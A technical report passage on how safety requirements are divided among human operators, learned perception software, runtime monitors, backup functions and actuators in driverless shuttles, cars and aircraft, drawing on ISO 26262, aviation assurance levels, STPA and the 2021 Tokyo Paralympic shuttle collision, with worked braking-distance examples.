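# Allocating safety requirements across operators, learning software, monitors and actuators in autonomous systems

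## What is divided, and among which parts

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a drone or a factory robot, that carries out a task without continuous human control. Like any machine that can hurt people, it has to meet safety requirements, which state what the system or a part of it must or must not do to keep the risk of harm acceptable. One part alone is rarely responsible for a requirement on the whole machine, so engineers allocate the requirement by assigning it, whole or in shares, to particular parts and people. These are human operators, software that has learned from data, software that plans, software that checks other software, and the machinery that moves.

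### A shuttle and a person crossing

Take the requirement that a driverless shuttle must not hit a person who crosses its path. The brakes cannot meet it by themselves, because they act only on command. A pedestrian detector, trained on images, can find the person but has no hold on the wheels. The planner, which is the software that chooses the next move, works from whatever the detector reports. A human on board may see what the cameras miss, but needs time to react. (Leaving the shuttle in the depot would meet the requirement perfectly, which is why a safety requirement only makes sense alongside a job to do.)

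Suppose a shuttle is travelling at 5 metres per second when a person steps out 6 metres ahead. If the brakes engage after half a second and slow the shuttle at 4 metres per second squared, it covers 2.5 metres during the delay and v²/2a = 25/8, or about 3.1 metres, while braking. It stops after about 5.6 metres, just short of the person. If a wet road halves the deceleration, braking alone takes 6.25 metres, so even a detector with no delay could not prevent a collision. At 4 metres per second, with the same half-second delay, the shuttle would stop on the wet road in exactly 6 metres, and any lower speed would leave a margin. Engineers can therefore assign the wet-road requirement to the planner, which can lower the speed, to the brakes and tyres, or to whoever decides when the shuttle runs, but not to the detector.

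On 26 August 2021, an e-Palette shuttle struck Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, in the Paralympic athletes' village in Tokyo. Toyota ran the automated electric vehicle with an operator on board. Kitazono escaped serious injury but missed his event because of cuts and bruises, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021). According to Toyota (2021), the shuttle was turning right when it detected a person in the intersection and stopped. The operator judged conditions safe, set it moving again, and then began to slow it manually. A sensor detected an approaching pedestrian and the automatic brakes engaged. The operator also applied the emergency brake, but the shuttle hit the pedestrian before it stopped. The intersection had no traffic signals, and the two guides stationed there had no adequate way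 to coordinate with the operators.

The sensor detected the pedestrian, and both the automatic system and the operator applied the brakes. Toyota concluded that pedestrians, operators or guides alone cannot ensure safety at such an intersection. Toyota named only people in that conclusion, although the automatic braking also came too late. The written reconstruction gives no speeds or distances, so we cannot tell from it whether the problem was late detection or the decision to restart. The remedies reallocated parts of the safety requirement. The operator took over control of speed and stopping from the software, a second staff member came on board, the warning sound was made louder, and the number of guides at intersections rose from 6 to more than 20.

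### The loop, and where each part sits on it

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. To sense, the system uses instruments to measure its surroundings; a barometer, for instance, measures air pressure. To understand, software derives more abstract facts from the measurements, such as altitude from air pressure, or the presence of a person at the kerb from an array of pixels. The measurements and derived facts together form the world model. The system then decides on a course of action and acts, which changes the surroundings, and it senses the result when the loop repeats.

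Learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data, interpret much of the system's surroundings. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows a typical driverless-car design with eight vision components in perception alone. The planner chooses what to do, using learned or hand-written methods, and actuators such as brakes and steering motors carry out its decisions.

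A monitor and a backup function sit beside the loop. The monitor is software that checks another component while the system runs and can block or replace its output. For example, it might compare the planner's intended path with raw laser range measurements and veto a path that runs through a solid object. After a veto, the backup function takes over. It is simpler than the main software, such as a routine that brakes to a halt, and engineers have better grounds for trusting it. The operator's place depends on the design. A person may watch the road, interpret an unusual scene for the software, approve a manoeuvre or press the brake.

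McDermid and colleagues derive separate requirements for understanding and for deciding. For understanding, analysts ask how errors in the world model could lead to a dangerous decision. For deciding, they ask which decisions would be dangerous even with a perfect world model. For example, a shuttle fails at understanding if it doesn't detect a pedestrian, and at deciding if it locates her correctly but pulls out anyway. A monitor that reads the same world model as the planner can catch a bad decision, but if the model wrongly shows an empty crossing, the monitor will also treat the crossing as empty.

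### Hazards, limits and safe stops

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some surroundings. For example, a shuttle may approach a crossing while its world model contains no people, which can lead to harm if someone is there but not if the crossing is empty. The National Academies set out a sequence in which engineers identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, devise mitigations, and only then write requirements, with a way to test each requirement.

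The law partly determines what risk is acceptable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of driverless vehicles for set areas, set routes and automated parking. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds the overall risk of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This limit applies to the whole vehicle and does not specify how much of the permitted risk may come from the detector and how much from the brakes.

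The same regulation defines the operational design domain as the conditions for which engineers designed the system, including geography, time of day, weather and type of road. Setting the limits of this domain also allocates safety requirements. If the domain excludes rain, nobody has to make the shuttle safe on a wet road, but a person or a component has to detect the rain.

When a trip cannot safely continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which the regulation describes as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Some other uses of the term also allow a degraded state in which the machine keeps moving, as an aircraft must. The term is ambiguous, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out. It may mean the state that the driving system can reach given its own limits, or the state that it should reach given the rest of the vehicle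 and the road. If a shuttle's software cannot pull over after losing one camera and the shuttle stops in a live traffic lane, it meets the first definition but not the second, because a better driving system in the same vehicle would have reached the shoulder. The second definition is more useful for setting requirements, since the first holds a weaker design to a lower standard. New United Nations rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which contains draft guidance for those rules, proposes leaving the end state open and lists a stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot as possible examples.

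Engineers defend all these choices in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. If the operator moves the shuttle to another town, engineers have to support the argument again for the new environment.

### What the levels of automation ask of a human

For road vehicles, the usual shorthand for the human's share is the six-level scale in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* contains the text that SAE issued jointly with ISO, the international standards body.

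| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn, or brake for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, respond to events and supervise |
| 3 | Drives, within its operational design domain | Stay ready to take over |
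| 4 | Drives within its domain and reaches a minimal risk condition unaided | Nothing, while the system is engaged |
| 5 | As level 4, without a restricted domain | Nothing, while the system is engaged |

At level 3, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. The levels describe roles that follow from the design, regardless of what people actually do. J3016 gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on but still has the role of driver. A level is therefore no evidence that anyone is performing the human's role.

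McDermid and colleagues doubt that the scale is very useful for safety. Shared control, at around levels 2 and 3, may be riskier than level 4 or 5 because people supervise automation poorly and handovers are difficult. They prefer to analyse directly which functions go to the human and which to the machine.

People also keep some tasks when a vehicle has no driver. Under the European Commission's regulation, an on-board operator may ask the system to stop safely, confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes at a standstill, or, after a safe stop, request a move at no more than 6 kilometres per hour to a better spot. A remote operator may do the same where that is safe. Neither operator may drive, but their judgement still matters, because confirming a manoeuvre at a standstill is close to what the e-Palette operator did shortly before the collision.

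### Tasks, rigour, budgets and responsibility

The word "allocation" covers four things: tasks, rigour, numerical budgets and responsibility. Tasks are what each part does. For example, the detector finds the person and the planner yields. Rigour is how carefully a team must build and check each part, which standards grade by integrity levels. Numerical budgets cap how often each part may fail or how late it may respond. In the shuttle example, engineers might split the half second into 0.1 seconds for the sensors, 0.2 for the detector, 0.1 for the planner and 0.1 for the brakes. Allocating responsibility means deciding who answers for the result.

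Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) write in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series, that legal and moral responsibility for an autonomous system's failures rests only with humans and organisations. A company can give a detector a task, a grade of rigour and a time limit, but it cannot make the detector answerable for a failure.

A design can get one of these right and another wrong. On the wet road, every part kept to its share of the half second, but the shuttle still hit someone because the time budget assumed a level of grip that no part was assigned to check. Rigorous development doesn't guarantee good performance either. A team can carry out every review that the strictest grade requires and still produce a detector that misses people in low sun, while a simple contact switch on the bumper, built with little formal review, may work nearly every time. A remote operator who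 approves a manoeuvre from a poor video feed has a task, and perhaps the blame, but little real control. When harm follows and nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Why learned components strain the older practice

Engineers can write down what a brake controller should do for each input, and testers can check the product against that description. According to the National Academies' report, a pedestrian detector is instead specified by a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Designers plot accuracy against the amount of training data, pick an accuracy target and estimate how much data they need to reach it. Choosing the target is already part of allocating safety requirements, because a lower target requires less data but leaves more errors for the rest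 of the system to catch.

Those errors also depend on the surroundings. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. An average error rate hides this dependence. Suppose that 1 percent of a detector's test encounters take place in low sun, and that it misses one pedestrian in ten there and none elsewhere. Its average miss rate is only one in a thousand, but on an evening route heading west the relevant rate is one in ten. These misses occur without any malfunction. European law accordingly separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without any fault, such as missed detections, fog and glare.

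Restricting the shuttle to good conditions gives limited protection, because the software that recognises bad conditions may also be learned. Fog can make the pedestrian detector and the fog detector fail together, which is a common-cause failure. The National Academies add that error estimates for detectors of bad conditions or unfamiliar objects assume that the test data represent what the system will later meet, and nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

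Researchers disagree about how much of the older practice still applies. Topcu and colleagues call for a major rethink and warn against merely repurposing existing methods. McDermid and colleagues hold that established principles, such as looking for single points of failure, still apply but need supplements. The second view fits allocation better, because engineers can still divide the shuttle's requirement in the old way, although they have to express the learned part's share as an error rate under named conditions. McDermid and colleagues concede that their method does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs.

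### What different kinds of evidence can show

Design standards record what experienced engineers agree to require of each part. Compliance shows that a team followed the method, but gives little evidence of how often the finished shuttle will hit people. Worked cases show whether anyone can translate a system-level requirement into a number for a detector. Proofs can establish that a planner or monitor never issues a forbidden command, if their assumptions about sensors and brakes hold. For perception based on neural networks, Topcu and colleagues expect only statistical evidence, and they list combining proofs with statistical evidence into one end-to-end guarantee as a problem that needs research. Probability calculations can combine the failure rates of several parts, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumption about whether those parts fail together.

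Controlled experiments are the best way to learn whether a monitor catches errors or a supervising human reacts in time, because researchers can vary one condition and hold the others constant. Their weakness is that simulators differ from routine driving on real roads. Accident investigations trace in detail how the parts, each with its share of the safety requirements, together failed to prevent one real accident, but they cannot show how often such failures occur. Fleet records do give rates, but for the vehicle, its remote staff and its streets combined, which makes it hard to attribute results to a single part.

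Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations vehicle forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 that require a safety case, credible testing and monitoring in service. The drafts relied more on these than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the forum's March session report, excerpted by GlobalAutoRegs. Monitoring in service addresses a difficulty that Topcu and colleagues described in 2020: nobody should deploy such systems at scale without assurance, but complete assurance is impossible without deployment at scale.

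## How standards and system architectures split a requirement

To support a safety case, engineers have to show that they built each part carefully enough for its share of the requirement. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 is the usual guide to how much care is enough. It covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as brakes that do not respond to a command. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as missed detections.

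### Grading a hazard

Under ISO 26262, analysts list the ways a vehicle could malfunction and the situations in which each malfunction would matter, then rate every combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, regardless of how often the part fails. At E4, the situation takes up more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and measures whether anyone can still avoid the harm after the malfunction.

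Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (the least demanding) to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add up the three numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

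The exposure rating depends on how finely the analysts divide up the situations. When they assess brake failure on a campus shuttle, driving near pedestrians would rate E4. If they split that into narrower situations, such as pedestrians at dusk or pedestrians in rain, each situation looks rare and its grade drops, although the shuttle is no safer. ISO 26262 forbids lowering a grade this way, but someone has to notice that the analysts have done it.

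### The driver's hidden share

At the highest severity and exposure, the grade depends entirely on controllability.

| Controllability | People expected to avoid the harm | Grade at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99 percent or more | B |
| C2 | 90 to 99 percent | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 percent | D |

Suppose a car's steering motor stops assisting in a bend. If analysts judge that 95 percent of drivers could still turn the wheel by force, they rate the hazard C2 and the motor's electronics need grade C. The design then relies on drivers to meet the rest of the requirement, though nobody wrote it down as a requirement on them or tested the person who bought the car. Analysts assume an average driver in suitable condition with standard training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*.

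If the same motor goes into a shuttle without a steering wheel, nobody can turn the wheels by force, so the controllability rating rises to C3 and the requirement to ASIL D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts this rise from automation level 3 upwards. At level 3 someone must still be ready to take over, but a handover takes several seconds, and a steering fault in a bend doesn't leave that much time.

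*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes the effect on the rest of the vehicle. Parts carried over from an ordinary car inherit higher grades than they were designed to meet, so engineers have to analyse them again. The paper also describes controllability as the ability of the driver "or others at risk" to act. That leaves a loophole for driverless vehicles, because an analyst could count on pedestrians to jump clear. Such a rating would implicitly assign part of the braking requirement to the people the brakes are meant to protect. Some pedestrians would jump clear, but one who is visually impaired may get no warning.

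There is no agreed replacement for the driver controllability rating. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. Rating everything C3 is cautious, but it gives a vehicle with a good backup function the same rating as one with none. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, several of whom work at the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose two measures as replacements in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a backup function and reach a minimal risk condition before the fault can cause harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

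To grade transferability, they want engineers to record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the manoeuvre and come to rest, where it stopped, and how often the manoeuvre succeeded. The grade depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a high grade requires many trials. A team that sees no failures in 300 trials can claim a success rate of at least about 99 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with about 90 percent after 30 trials without a failure. They also compare the backup manoeuvre the vehicle was designed to perform with the one its surroundings allow. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the shoulder may only be able to stop in its lane if snow has blocked the shoulder.

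This is more informative than a blanket C3, but it risks double counting. Engineers usually lower a grade by splitting the requirement. If a good backup has already lowered the main software's grade through transferability, they can't also use that backup to justify a split.

### Splitting a D requirement

Building every part to ASIL D is expensive, and there is no agreed way to do it for a learned detector. ISO 26262 therefore lets engineers decompose a D requirement between two redundant parts, as C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Engineers write the original grade in brackets after each new one, so both parts of a B plus B split are marked B(D). They still integrate and test the pair to D.

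The shuttle must brake for a person within its stopping distance. For B plus B, engineers could build one channel from cameras and another from laser scanners, each able to command the brakes. If they had more confidence in the laser channel, they could build it to C and the camera channel to A. For D plus QM, they could leave the learned detector and planner at QM and add a monitor, built to D, that brakes for any solid object ahead. The monitor alone would then have to satisfy the safety requirement, and nobody would have to produce safety evidence for the rest.

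Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone. A detector built to ASIL C and a brake built to ASIL A do not together meet an ASIL D requirement, because both must work for the shuttle to stop. If two channels share a single brake, that brake must still meet ASIL D.

The two parts must also be independent. Engineers look for cascading failures, in which one part's fault disables the other, and for common causes such as a shared power supply, clock or cooling fan. Two copies of the same program do not qualify, since they contain the same mistakes. Two networks trained on the same images may well share blind spots too. How much this reduces safety depends on the probability that both fail together, which cannot be determined from the standard's letter grades.

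The permitted splits of a D requirement are easy to remember by counting A to D as 1 to 4, since the parts always add up to 4 (3 + 1, 2 + 2 or 4 + 0). But the letters are only ranks, so the sum doesn't show that two B-grade developments leave as few dangerous design faults as one D-grade development. The case for decomposition depends on the two parts being independent, and therefore on how well developers have searched for causes that could make both fail.

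### Careful design and low failure rates

One of the two kinds of requirement set by an integrity level is rigour in development, to guard against design faults such as a wrong line of code. A design fault is present in every copy from the start, so a failure rate per hour doesn't describe it well. For software at ASIL D, ISO 26262 strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, while at ASIL B it is enough to exercise every branch.

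Hardware also wears out and breaks at random, and here the standard sets numbers.

| Grade | Dangerous random hardware failures per hour | Faults that are harmless or covered, so that none is dangerous alone | Remaining faults that do not stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | 90 percent | 60 percent |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | 97 percent | 80 percent |
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | 99 percent | 90 percent |

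The last column is needed because a backup brake that has failed unnoticed gives no protection when the main brake later fails. Decomposition lowers the rigour required for each part but does not change these hardware targets, so two B(D) channels must together still meet the D figure. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would have about 0.3 dangerous hardware failures a year in total.

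A learned detector fits neither demand. If it misses one pedestrian in a thousand and the shuttle meets ten an hour, it misses one every hundred hours, a million times the hardware figure for D. Most misses would do no harm, because the pedestrian is not in the way or the detector finds her a moment later, but it is hard to close a gap that large with such allowances. The miss is also not a design fault in the ordinary sense, since no line of code is wrong. Building the detector's software to B gives good grounds to believe that the computer runs the network faithfully, but little evidence about whether the network recognises people.

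Some measures of rigour also become meaningless for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. The same difficulty appears in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation on a draft aviation standard for learned components. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, either correct or incorrect, but also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. These two ideas are compatible only if a "correct" model is one that errs no more often than an agreed rate, which somebody must set.

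### Brakes, steering and interlocks

The older methods suit actuators best. Engineers know how motors, valves and seals fail, can measure how often they fail, and can install duplicates. In an ordinary car, though, the driver provides much of the backup. If the power assistance for the brakes fails, the driver can still work the hydraulics by pushing hard on the pedal, and if the steering motor fails, the driver can still steer because a steel column links the steering wheel to the road wheels.

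A driverless vehicle needs a substitute for the driver's muscle power as a backup for braking and steering. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* concludes that most elements need redundancy, so that no single fault stops the vehicle from reaching a minimal risk condition. For braking, a common arrangement pairs an electric booster with the pump of the stability control system, each with its own controller and power supply, and keeps the electric parking brake in reserve. For steering, one motor can have two separate sets of windings and electronics, so that half the force remains after a fault. If all steering force is lost, braking the wheels on one side harder than the other can still turn the vehicle a little.

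What such a system should do after a fault depends on whether stopping is safe. Shinde and colleagues distinguish three designs:

- A fail-safe design goes straight to a safe state, usually a standstill.
- A fail-degraded design keeps going with reduced performance, for instance long enough to reach the shoulder.
- A fail-operational design keeps full performance by means of duplicate parts.

Brakes can often be made mechanically fail-safe. On many heavy trucks, air pressure holds the parking brake off against a spring, so if a hose bursts, the spring applies the brake. Steering has no equivalent, because no wheel angle is safe on every road.

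How long steering must keep working after a fault depends largely on speed. Suppose steering fails on entry to a bend, the wheels stay straight, and half a second later the brakes begin to slow the vehicle at the 4 metres per second squared assumed earlier for the shuttle on a dry road. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle stops within 5.6 metres, and in a bend with a 20-metre radius it ends up about 0.8 metres off its path. A truck at 25 metres per second needs about 91 metres to stop, and even in a gentle bend with a 400-metre radius it ends up about 10 metres off its path, across several lanes or in a ditch. Engineers could argue for fail-safe steering on the shuttle if its route leaves a metre of clear space, but not on the truck. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so airliners have several independent hydraulic or electrical supplies for their control surfaces.

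A mechanical or electrical interlock meets a safety requirement without relying on software. It makes a dangerous combination of conditions physically impossible, or cuts the power when one occurs. For example, opening the gate of a factory robot's cage disconnects the motors, whatever the robot's program is doing. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, replaced hardware interlocks used on an earlier model with software checks, which left the software responsible for preventing overdoses. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses.

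Interlocks only work for conditions that a switch or valve can sense. A door switch can keep the shuttle from driving off with its door open, but it can't detect that a child is about to step off the kerb. An interlock also applies even when stopping is dangerous. If the door jams open while the shuttle is on a railway crossing, the interlock holds it there. Engineers may therefore need to add a guarded override, which passes the requirement to whoever is authorised to use it.

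### Four patterns from aviation

Civil aviation grades functions by development assurance level, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. As with cars, the level determines how rigorously a function must be developed, and engineers set failure rates separately. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examined how the established ways of arranging components affect these levels, and what changes when the complex component is a neural network. They know the approval process first-hand, since all but one worked for BAE Systems or as a contractor at NASA, and two sit on the committee drafting the aviation standard for learned components.

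In a single-channel design, one component does the whole job and must meet the entire requirement, both the failure rate and the level. One example is a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted way to determine such a network's failure rate, and consider the design unlikely to be acceptable where safety requirements are moderate or higher.

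An active-monitor design adds a component that checks the complex function and disconnects its output, or marks it invalid, when something is wrong. Engineers typically build the monitor to level A and the complex function to level C, because a wrong output does harm only if the monitor fails to stop it. The monitor is also easier to verify. A check that a commanded bank angle lies within limits is short enough to verify exhaustively, whereas the function that chooses the angle may run to many thousands of lines. But once the monitor disconnects the function, nothing replaces it, so the design suits functions that the aircraft can do without for a while.

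A backup design covers the loss of a function. The main component has to detect its own failure, shut itself off and alert a backup. Aviation guidance allows the main component to be at level A and the backup at level C if they are independent enough. For a learned main function, Fenn and colleagues consider the reverse, with the backup at A and the network at C. A crashed computer is easy to detect, but a network that mistakes a white lorry for sky produces output that looks normal, which makes it hard for the network to detect its own failure.

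Combining the two designs solves part of this problem, as in the shuttle described earlier, where a monitor can reject the planner's output and switch to a simple braking routine. The monitor and braking routine are both at level A, and the more complex planner can be at level C.

The backup then deserves as much attention as the monitor. If the monitor rejects the planner whenever it rains, the backup will drive for much of the year in a wet city. Switching to the backup can also create a new hazard, for example if the vehicle brakes hard with a bus close behind. Fenn and colleagues add that the conditions for switching may come from tests that the network's developers carried out to the lower level of rigour, even though the level A monitor depends on those conditions.

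### One credit and three conditions

Designers can use the reduction from A to C only once in a design. Suppose a drone has a level A requirement not to hit other aircraft, and its designers have already split it between an independent ground-based system at A and the on-board avoidance software at C. They can't then add a monitor inside the on-board software to lower the learned function to E. Without this rule, designers could keep adding layers until they no longer had to build the learned function with any rigour. ISO 26262, by contrast, lets engineers split a C(D) requirement again into B(D) and A(D) if they can show independence each time. The aviation rule seems safer for learned components, because their independence is the hardest thing to show.

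Where the monitor, switch and backup must reach level A, current practice sets three conditions, according to Fenn and colleagues:

- The developers must assure the learned function to at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

Engineers can in principle keep the monitor from failing by giving it separate hardware and memory, but Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether the other two conditions are feasible. Level C requires an accepted process for learned components, and none existed when they wrote. Detecting every failure is harder still, because the monitor would have to find every pedestrian the detector missed. A simple component that could do this would make the detector unnecessary.

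Designers can require less of the monitor in several ways. The monitor can check only whether outputs stay within safe limits, but someone has to define those limits without reference to what the network saw. It can use a separate sensor to check for conditions that degrade the network, such as darkness, but this helps only if the developers know what those conditions are. It can also check for unfamiliar inputs, but many monitors that do this are themselves learned, so they raise the same problem as the network. Runtime assurance, a version of the combined pattern, has mathematical guarantees, but they also depend on what the monitor can sense.

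Where engineers draw the boundary of the learned function also matters. Teams often clean and rescale images before the network receives them. Fenn and colleagues warn that if the monitor receives the same prepared images, the preparation software needs the monitor's level of assurance, because a fault in that software could corrupt the input to both the network and the monitor.

Fenn and colleagues also discuss a pattern that applies to the shuttle's wet-road problem. A learned component estimates tyre grip and its own uncertainty, and when the uncertainty passes a limit, a simple function substitutes a worst-case value. The shuttle's planner would then plan for wet-road braking and slow down. This assigns the grip assumption to a specific component, which the original time budget failed to do. The pattern fails if the network gives a wrong estimate with low uncertainty. One variant tolerates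 more uncertainty when the situation seems low-risk, but they reject it for aircraft because it uses up margin meant for unforeseen conditions.

Two channels are not always redundant. One experimental collision-avoidance system for drones saves memory and power by using neural networks for most inputs and a lookup table where the networks perform poorly. Each channel covers its own part of the input range, so if either fails, the function is lost for that part. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is in effect a single channel, with no reduction in the assurance level required of the networks.

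### Accidents in which nothing fails

These methods are mostly used to work out how a part could fail and what would catch the failure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that this approach misses many accidents in complex systems that arise from interactions between parts working as designed. ISO 26262 is open to this objection because, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes, it defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Leveson based system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on her own view of how accidents arise, and it treats safety as a matter of control.

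Analysts using STPA first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they identify unsafe control actions, which are cases where it would be hazardous to withhold the command, give it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out why a controller might take such an action, often because its information about the situation is out of date. They turn each finding into a constraint on a person, a component or the link between them.

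In the Tokyo collision, the operator set the stopped e-Palette shuttle moving again shortly before it hit a pedestrian. Analysts looking for failed parts would find little, because the sensor, the software and the operator all responded. STPA starts from the unsafe control action, which here is the operator's command to proceed while someone is about to enter the shuttle's path. The operator could have judged the stopped scene correctly and still not known who was approaching. The guides at the crossing might have known, but they had no adequate link to the operator, which the STPA diagram would show as a missing arrow.

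It would also show that the operator and the software both control the shuttle's motion. It could lead to constraints that a better grade for the brakes would not have produced. One is that the shuttle must stay put until its own sensors detect that the crossing and its approaches are clear, even after the operator tells it to go. Another is that a guide must be able to stop the shuttle directly.

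Engineers who decompose by component also begin with functions of the whole aircraft or vehicle, and they consider more than failed parts. Fenn and colleagues describe a method for software that asks whether a message could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value, which is close to STPA's list. They present Leveson's approach as a broader way to analyse similar deviations. ISO 21448 already covers hazards that arise without faults and includes STPA among the methods engineers can use.

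STPA may establish that a shuttle must not move until its approaches are clear, but it doesn't specify how rigorously to build the check or how often the check may fail, and a supplier needs both. Supporters of STPA leave out probabilities on purpose because they doubt that software errors and human decisions have meaningful failure rates. That doubt is reasonable for an operator's judgement, but much less so for hardware such as a brake valve.

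It is best to use STPA first and then decomposition. Decomposition can divide only the requirements that someone has written down, and in Tokyo the missing requirement concerned coordination between people. STPA is better at finding such gaps, though it depends on the analysts drawing the right diagram. Once they have identified a constraint, they still need integrity levels and failure rates, which are the only developed way to tell each supplier how good its part must be.

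### The technical standards in late 2026

For cars, the main document on learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the requirements, data, testing and monitoring of these components. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews within three years and that has less standing than a full international standard.

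Aviation's counterpart is the draft standard behind the committee presentation quoted earlier, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE. In August 2025, the two bodies were working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027. The August 2025 draft covered only models trained on labelled data that stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. If the level C limit stays, the standard would supply the recognised process that the combined pattern lacks for building the learned function to that level, but it would not help the monitor detect every failure.

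The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was similarly cautious in the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024. It said it would initially accept no learned constituent (the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and outputs) containing items at level A or B. It also ruled out lowering the level of any item inside the constituent, so designers who want credit for a monitor have to put it outside. This agrees with Fenn and colleagues' warning about shared image preparation. For ground-based air traffic software, the 2025 draft standard went one level higher than EASA's paper allowed, so following the standard might not have been enough for approval.

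Binding European rules are further off. EASA's first formal proposal, on trustworthy AI in aviation, dates from 10 November 2025, and a proposed third issue of its concept paper from 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement. Comments on the formal proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

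The United States has started from individual products instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the Federal Aviation Administration and Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, agreed on a method of compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

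## Deriving the learned component's requirement: worked cases

An integrity level specifies how carefully a supplier must build a pedestrian detector, but the people who train the detector need a target score on a set of test images. They have to derive that score from the requirement on the whole vehicle. For a vehicle that must stop in time, the derivation starts with distance.

Suppose the shuttle moves from its campus to a road where it travels at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour). It now has stronger brakes, which slow it at 6 metres per second squared, and 0.8 seconds pass between the image that confirms a person ahead and the moment the brakes take hold. Its stopping distance is:

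vt + v²/2a = 13.4 × 0.8 + 13.4²/12 ≈ 10.7 + 15.0 = 25.7 metres

The shuttle therefore has to confirm the person from at least 25.7 metres away. If worn brakes or a wet road cut the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the required distance grows to 33.2 metres. This makes detection harder even though the detector is unchanged, because a person at 33.2 metres looks about 23 percent shorter in the image than at 25.7 metres.

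Suppose instead that the software only sounds an alert and a person on board presses the brake. If this adds 2 seconds (an assumed round figure), the shuttle travels another 26.8 metres before it starts to brake. The detector then has to work at 52.5 metres with good brakes, or 60 metres with weak ones.

### From the vehicle to the detector

A research group at the University of York has developed systematic methods for such derivations. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages for a complete autonomous system. Engineers describe where the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios from causing harm. They turn the concept into safety requirements, propose a design, look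 for failures the design could introduce, plan for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result.

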